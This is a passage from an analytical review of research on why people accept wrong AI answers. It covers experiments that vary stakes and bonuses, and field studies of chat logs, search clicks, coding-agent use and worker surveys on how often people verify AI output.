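Here, unlike in the puzzle experiment, higher stakes reduced the loss from having the AI. The loss fell from 20 points to 13 when advice was automatic and from 17 to 11 in the preceding experiment, but hardly changed in the experiment with confidence ratings.

Even with stakes, people who received advice automatically got 14% of questions right and 79% wrong, losing an average of 6.5 cents a question. People without AI lost less than a cent. Effort cannot explain why the people given advice did not decline to answer more often, because saying "I don't know" takes about as little effort as any response can.

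Their confidence is a better explanation. Under this pay rule, answering is worthwhile for anyone more than 50% sure of their answer. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with stakes and AI were 73.5% sure on average, compared with 37.7% for people with stakes but no AI. Someone who is 73.5% sure expects to gain 4.7 cents by answering, so answering was the right choice given what these people believed.

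Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI was nearly always wrong, using it cannot be sensible delegation. That holds only if people know the AI is wrong, and participants received no feedback telling them so. Three newer models the researchers tried were often right on the same questions, though all three failed on one question. A person who uses such models could reasonably expect a correct answer. The experiments show clearly that people believed the AI, but not whether they did so because of past experience or because the answer was fluent. The researchers also did not ask people beforehand how often they expected the AI to be right.

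### When higher stakes made things worse

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease from X-rays of invented creatures built from blocks. A creature was ill if it had at least two of the listed symptoms. Participants judged 40 X-rays alone and then judged the same 40 in a different order with an AI that was right on 28 of them. One group expected a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild, while the other expected £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening.

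People with higher stakes spent longer on each X-ray when they had the AI's help, but they were no more accurate overall and accepted more of its wrong diagnoses. This is the opposite of what Vasconcelos and colleagues found and what Johnson had predicted.

The bonus rules may be partly responsible. In the low-stakes group, the bonus shrank as accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. In the high-stakes group, it shrank as accuracy fell from 90% to 75%. If the bonus reached zero at the lower limit, someone in the low-stakes group who expected to get 28 X-rays right, the same number as by copying the AI, would gain 25p for one more right answer. In the high-stakes group, that person would need three more right answers to earn any bonus. The larger bonus was therefore a weaker incentive for people who doubted that they could reach 75%.

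The description of the disease may have mattered too. People who fear missing a fatal illness tend to diagnose it more often. If most of the AI's mistakes were false alarms, these people would agree with more of them without trusting the AI more.

Still, the extra time is evidence against the idea that the high-stakes group accepted the advice without thinking. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct first diagnosis that the AI contradicted. Each standard deviation of extra time multiplied the odds by about 3.1. For the high-stakes group, that figure is multiplied by 0.32, which gives almost exactly 1. These estimates imply that taking longer made no difference under high stakes, although Johnson describes people in that group as deferring more the longer they took. They seem to have thought longer without getting closer to an answer they could defend.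 Johnson suggests that people in that position may hand the decision to the AI, perhaps to share the responsibility.

### A bonus for solving the problem alone

Holstein and colleagues changed what participants were paid for but kept the total amount the same. Their model recommends a bonus that offsets the effort of solving a problem alone. They tested this bonus on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and a label showing its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or solve the problem themselves.

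The experiment compared standard pay with two bonus schemes. One paid a bonus for every photograph that people solved correctly themselves, and the other paid a larger bonus only for those where the AI's confidence was low.

| | Standard pay | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus when AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it oneself | None | 3p | 6p |
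| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Right answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but part of the drop is illusory, because anyone who chose to solve the problem had already seen the AI's answer and could type it in to collect the bonus. Several participants said they did this. The acceptance rates also cover every photograph, not just the ones the AI got wrong.

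The gains in accuracy are doubtful. Holstein and colleagues report a highly significant overall difference between the targeted bonus and standard pay (*t* = 5.04), but put its size at 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, a difference that small would ordinarily give a *t* of about 0.5, well within chance. The more interesting gain of 7 points, on photographs where people do better than the AI, would give about 1.4. The published tests appear to greatly overstate how precise data from 60 people per group can be. The experiment shows that people respond to money when they choose between two buttons, but it doesn't establish whether they caught more errors.

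The group on standard pay accepted the AI's answer on 73% of the photographs where the AI does better than people, and on only 22% of those where people do better. A person following a general impression of the AI would have accepted both kinds about equally often. These people had a confidence label and a photograph that took a moment to look at, and they judged the suggestions one by one without any special incentive.

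### A month's income for a right answer

If a bonus of a few cents doesn't reduce errors, a defender of the effort-cost explanation can say it was too small. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested reasoning errors at much higher stakes, though without AI. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi questions that people often get wrong, first without a bonus and then with one. The bonus was either 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) or 13,000 ($130), and the larger bonus was more than the median participant's monthly income. Each student answered two questions for a bonus, and one of them, chosen at random, counted.

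The tasks included two puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, including the bat and the ball. In another task, people estimated how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive scan, given that 1% of women have it, the scan detects 80% of cases, and it wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. The answer is 0.8/(0.8 + 9.5), or about 8%, but most people give a much higher number because they overlook how rare the disease is. People also chose which cards to turn over to test a rule.

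| Task | Right answers, $1.30 | Right answers, $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | 48% |
| Probabilities, as percentages | 11% | 8% |
| Probabilities, as counts with a diagram | 25% | 33% |
| Card rule, abstract | 19% | 14% |
| Card rule, about the legal drinking age | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. A fourth task measured how far an irrelevant number pulled people's estimates towards it, and the higher bonus made no difference there. Students did try harder for $130, spending about 40% longer on each question. Sixty-eight researchers and students had forecast that performance would rise by about 25% from the lower bonus to the higher one.

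These results are a problem for the effort-cost explanation of errors like the bat and the ball. Each question had an even chance of counting, so a right answer was worth $65 on average. A student who was 99% sure of "10 cents" would have gained about 65 cents on average, roughly a sixth of a day's income, by adding up the two prices and correcting any mistake. Saving effort can't explain skipping one addition for that much money, so the students who still got it wrong must have felt no doubt or not seen how to test the answer. Their average confidence on these puzzles was 6.2 out of 7.

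The results do not fit a simple dual-process account either. At the higher stakes, students spent about three and a half minutes on each of these puzzles, including reading time, more than enough time for analytical thinking to start. Enke and colleagues conclude that many such errors are conceptual, because extra effort doesn't supply "the right way of looking at the problem". Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test may have improved most because its wrong answers are easy to disprove once a person thinks to test them.

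Enke and colleagues also say that their results cast doubt on rational inattention. Such a theory could still explain the results if extra thought improves accuracy only slightly, and students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. But even one point was worth 65 cents at the higher stakes. If the extra minute caused that gain, students who understood its value should have kept thinking for much longer. They probably stopped because they believed they had finished.

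In Nairobi, raising pay a hundredfold improved Cognitive Reflection Test scores by 10 points. Shaw and Nave found a 22-point improvement on adapted versions of such puzzles when they offered 20 cents, a lottery entry and feedback. The participants and puzzles differed, but feedback probably accounted for much of the 22-point improvement.

### Which causes remain

When people keep making errors although accuracy pays, four causes are possible. The table shows which of them each experiment can exclude.

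| Experiment | Reward too small | Too much trust in the AI | Inability | Unchecked intuition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, mazes | Possible | Less likely, since practice revealed errors | Possible | Possible |
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | Possible | Less likely, since feedback revealed errors | Excluded for the 19-point loss | Possible |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, films | Excluded for not declining | Likely | Excluded for the 13-point loss | Possible |
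| Johnson, X-rays | Possible | Possible | Likely | Less likely, since people took longer |
| Holstein and colleagues, photographs | Possible, since total pay did not rise | Less likely, since labels showed confidence | Possible | Possible |
| Enke and colleagues, no AI | Excluded | Does not apply | Possible | Possible |

The two losses in the table measure how much worse people did with AI than in a comparison without it. An inability to answer correctly cannot explain these losses because, on average, those people would have given the right answer without the AI.

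No experiment rules out unchecked intuition, but this is weak support because unchecked intuition is the hardest of the four causes to observe. The strongest evidence for it is the 19-point loss in the puzzle experiment, where participants could have solved the puzzles, were paid for solving them, and had seen the chatbot's answers fail. The main remaining alternative is that the reward, 20 cents and a lottery ticket, was too small.

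An experiment could distinguish between unchecked intuition and the cost of checking by offering people with a faulty chatbot the Nairobi bonus, a month's income, for solving puzzles correctly. The researchers would tell everyone how often the chatbot errs and use puzzles whose answers take seconds to test. If people who can solve such puzzles alone still adopted the chatbot's wrong answers, the cost of checking could not be the reason.

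## Evidence from everyday use of AI

Most participants in the experiments stood to gain a few cents, or nothing, by checking an AI's answer. At work, people can lose a client or a job over a wrong answer, and they decide for themselves what to verify. Researchers have studied this everyday checking through chat logs, browsing records, observation and surveys. They rarely know whether the AI was right, so they can measure how often people check but not how often they accept wrong answers. They also don't assign stakes or the effort of checking at random, so people who check more may differ from others in many ways.

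### Replies to a chatbot

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs come from 98,007 conversations in two collections. One contains conversations that people shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and the other contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to release.

A language model labelled the replies. Asking for a source or writing "Are you sure?" counted as checking, disputing the answer counted as challenging, and carrying on without doing either counted as accepting. About a quarter of the pairs were excluded, mostly because the answer contained nothing to check or the reply didn't engage with it. In a sample of the labels, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels. Nobody measured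 how many checks the model missed.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the remaining answers. Typing "Are you sure?" takes a couple of seconds, so effort alone doesn't seem to explain why users didn't do it more often. But the same AI that gave the answer responds to the question, so asking may not expose an error. Many users may also have checked answers elsewhere, which the logs would record as acceptance.

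The table shows how features of an answer were related to the user's reply, after adjustment for topic, length, chatbot and other differences. A ratio of 1.10 means, for example, 11 checks for every 100 acceptances instead of 10.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
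| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Confident wording | 0.96 | 1.08 |

If people weigh the benefit of checking, they should check much more often when an AI admits uncertainty, because an error is more likely, but checking increased by only 10%. Confident wording didn't reliably reduce checking, which fits poorly with Shaw and Nave's view that confident answers lead people to surrender their judgment.

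The result for web addresses resembles the benefit of links in the experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta. People may have opened the page and come back with an objection. But chatbots may give links mainly to users who have already asked for evidence, in which case the scrutiny came before the link. Only 1.33% of answers contained a web address, while 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority. The released records may be missing links that users saw on screen, but if they are roughly complete, most users who wanted to check an answer would have had to find a source themselves.

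Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five usable exchanges, users questioned about 70% or more of the answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%). A program that won't run is visibly wrong, as is a highlighted path that goes through a wall, so both explanations can account for the difference.

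Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. When Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation, estimates of this difference fell to between about −3 and +8 points, so questioning one answer did little to make users question the next. The original link may have arisen because some users are habitually sceptical or because some conversations contained worse answers.

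### Sources that few people open

Browsing records can show some of the checks that chat logs miss. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025. Google showed an AI summary for 12,593 of their 68,879 searches. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

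A click takes about a second, so the low rate of checking seems to fit the dual-process explanation, which predicts that people check little even when it is easy. But checking also requires reading the page, and many searches concern things that hardly matter. The records don't measure how much a right answer mattered to the person searching.

People say they click source links more often than Pew Research Center's data shows. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links. Even if that third clicked only a quarter of the time and everyone else never did, the overall rate would be about 8%, eight times what Pew recorded. The two studies covered different countries, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. People also click for reasons other than checking. Of the chatbot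 users who click through to sources, 44% do so to verify facts, according to Reuters Institute figures in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*.

Telling people to judge an answer's accuracy doesn't necessarily make them open its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 students this instruction and had them use nine AI systems. Even with the system whose references drew the most attention, the students clicked on only about 12% of them. The students must have thought about accuracy, since judging it was their task. They may have relied on what they already knew, for instance about why leaves change colour, or thought the answers sounded plausible enough.

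Most participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues opened the evidence, but they had it on the same screen and faced a question about it after each claim. The students had to leave the page and received no such reminder. Either difference could explain the result, and 12 people are too few to tell which does.

Whether people check AI answers may be largely a matter of habit. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants could use other sources to check a chatbot's answers to six questions. The two most common patterns were consulting sources outside the AI on all six questions (82 participants) and on none (63). Most people in the Theta experiment were similarly consistent. But someone who decided separately whether each answer was worth checking would also behave this way if all six questions seemed equally important and equally easy to check. Mixing trivial questions with important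 ones would show whether people treat them differently.

### When the AI writes a whole program

A coding agent can produce far more material than a chatbot giving a short answer, and reading it all takes time. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers from a large company in the Philippines use Cline, an agent that drafts a plan, writes a program and runs it. The engineers had between less than one year and more than ten years of experience. Each asked Cline for a script to find an Excel file with a "dashboard" sheet and copy its data into a new workbook. They had no time limit. A moderator recorded what they did, and afterwards they answered questions about the work from memory. The researchers used the moderator's record and the engineers' answers to judge how well the engineers had recalled, understood, analysed and evaluated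 the work.

All four paid close attention at the start, and three carefully read the conversation that led to the plan. While Cline wrote the code, two looked around the room, and a third said, "I'm not reading all of that." At the end, they looked mainly at the Excel file rather than the code. None could say how many functions the program had, and only two understood what the first one did. When asked to evaluate the result, they said that it worked, that it was what they wanted, that they trusted Cline, or that the code was readable and well documented.

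Catalan and colleagues describe this both as choosing the checks that take least effort and as System 1 thinking. The first fits the engineers' behaviour better, because they did check the program by looking at its output. Suppose such a program is right 80% of the time, and looking at its output reveals 90% of errors. If the output looks right, the chance of a remaining error is 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. Reading the code is then worth about an eighth as much as before. The remaining errors could still be serious, since a program that handles one folder correctly may fail on another.

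One engineer found inconsistencies in Cline's output and gave it clearer instructions until the output was consistent. A dual-process theorist would say that a visible fault made him doubt the work. The other three saw no fault, so their behaviour doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The task also had no consequences, and even a careful reader might forget the number of functions. The study had only four participants, so it can suggest how engineers check but not how many check this way.

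Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used language models to classify users' behaviour in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week. When Claude produced code, documents or similar work, users gave more detailed instructions than in other conversations, but they were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

A long document takes more effort to check than a short answer, as the effort-cost explanation requires. It may also look finished, so users don't doubt it. Anthropic suggests this second possibility and a third, that users test code or show drafts to colleagues outside the chat, which would make the drop misleading. The four engineers did most of their checking by opening a file, which would not have been recorded in a chat log.

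### What workers say about checking

Surveys can cover checking wherever it happens. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly described 936 tasks they had done with it. They reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks, but that figure includes activities such as setting goals and improving prompts, so it is not a rate of checking. In their descriptions, 114 participants mentioned comparing the AI's answer with outside sources or their own knowledge, and only 23 mentioned looking up sources that the AI had cited. The second number fits the low click rates, and the first suggests that some checking happens where click records would not connect it to the AI.

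Participants rated their confidence on five-point scales and explained why they did or did not think critically. Their answers fit surprisingly well with the rule for when to check.

| Part of the checking rule | What workers reported |
|---|---|
| Chance that the AI is wrong | Each extra point of confidence in the AI halved the odds of critical thinking |
| Chance of correcting an error | Each extra point of confidence in judging the AI's output multiplied the odds by about 1.4 |
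| Value of a right answer | 116 people mentioned harm they wanted to avoid; 55 called a task trivial |
| Cost of checking | 44 people mentioned lack of time |

Halving the odds would lower a 59% chance of critical thinking to about 42%. Confidence in the AI on the task predicted critical thinking, while general trust in AI did not. This counts against the idea that people rely on one general impression of an AI's competence, though general trust could still affect critical thinking by influencing people's confidence in the AI on each task. People with a stronger habit of reflecting on their work also reported more critical thinking. Similarly, people with a higher need for cognition did better with Shaw and Nave's faulty chatbot.

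The reasons participants gave are less reliable than the pattern. A salesperson with a daily quota said there was little time to think about the results, which is a clear case of weighing the time that checking would take. Another participant wanted a passage to sound more professional, knew ChatGPT could do it, and "just never thought about it". That sounds like unchecked intuition, but it could also be a sensible habit learned from earlier successes.

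People can't report a check that never occurred to them, and when asked in a survey why they didn't make it, they may come up with a sensible reason afterwards. Surveys therefore tend to make skipped checks look more deliberate than they were. Chat logs, by contrast, understate how much people check, because they leave out checks made elsewhere. Lee and colleagues also gave participants examples of critical thinking beforehand, which may have led them to remember or report more of it.

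### How many people verify

Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, asked 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria whether they verified AI answers. Of these, 84.6% said they checked answers against other sources, most often Google, and they typically used one source. The researchers recruited through social media and professional networks, and 95% of the sample was under 35, so it doesn't represent either country.

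People who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources were more likely to check than those who did not (91.5% against 80.8%). The effort-cost explanation predicts this, but people who check also discover more errors, so the checking may have led to the complaints. People with slow or weak internet connections checked slightly less often than others (80.7% against 87.2%). Connection quality is the closest these surveys come to measuring how hard it is to check. The difference is in the predicted direction but could easily be due to chance.

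*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey in 47 countries, reports a very different figure. Of the employees who used AI, two thirds said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it (42% at least sometimes and 24% rarely). The two surveys needn't conflict, because a person who checks important answers and copies the rest would say yes to both questions. To find out whether people choose well which answers to check, researchers would have to ask how often they check more important and less important ones.

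Employees under more strain also reported more careless use of AI (a correlation of 0.31). This agrees with the experiments in which time pressure increased overreliance, and it fits either explanation.

### Stakes at work and in experiments

Many workers in Lee and colleagues' survey said they thought critically because they feared the consequences of a mistake. One pharmacist checked documents for a professional review because errors could have led to suspension. Many users told the Reuters Institute that they verify AI answers about health and politics. Microsoft Research, where most of the survey's authors work, also concludes that people evaluate AI output more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. That conclusion is based on the reasons people gave, since the statistical model of critical thinking didn't include a measure of stakes.

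These accounts agree with the maze experiment, in which higher pay reduced overreliance, but they describe only people's attempts to check, not whether they succeed. In Johnson's experiment, people with more at stake took longer over each X-ray but accepted more wrong diagnoses. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 58 workers said they had trouble judging the AI's answers, often because they didn't know the subject well enough. A person who checks an important answer but misses the error would appear careful in a survey and overreliant in an experiment.
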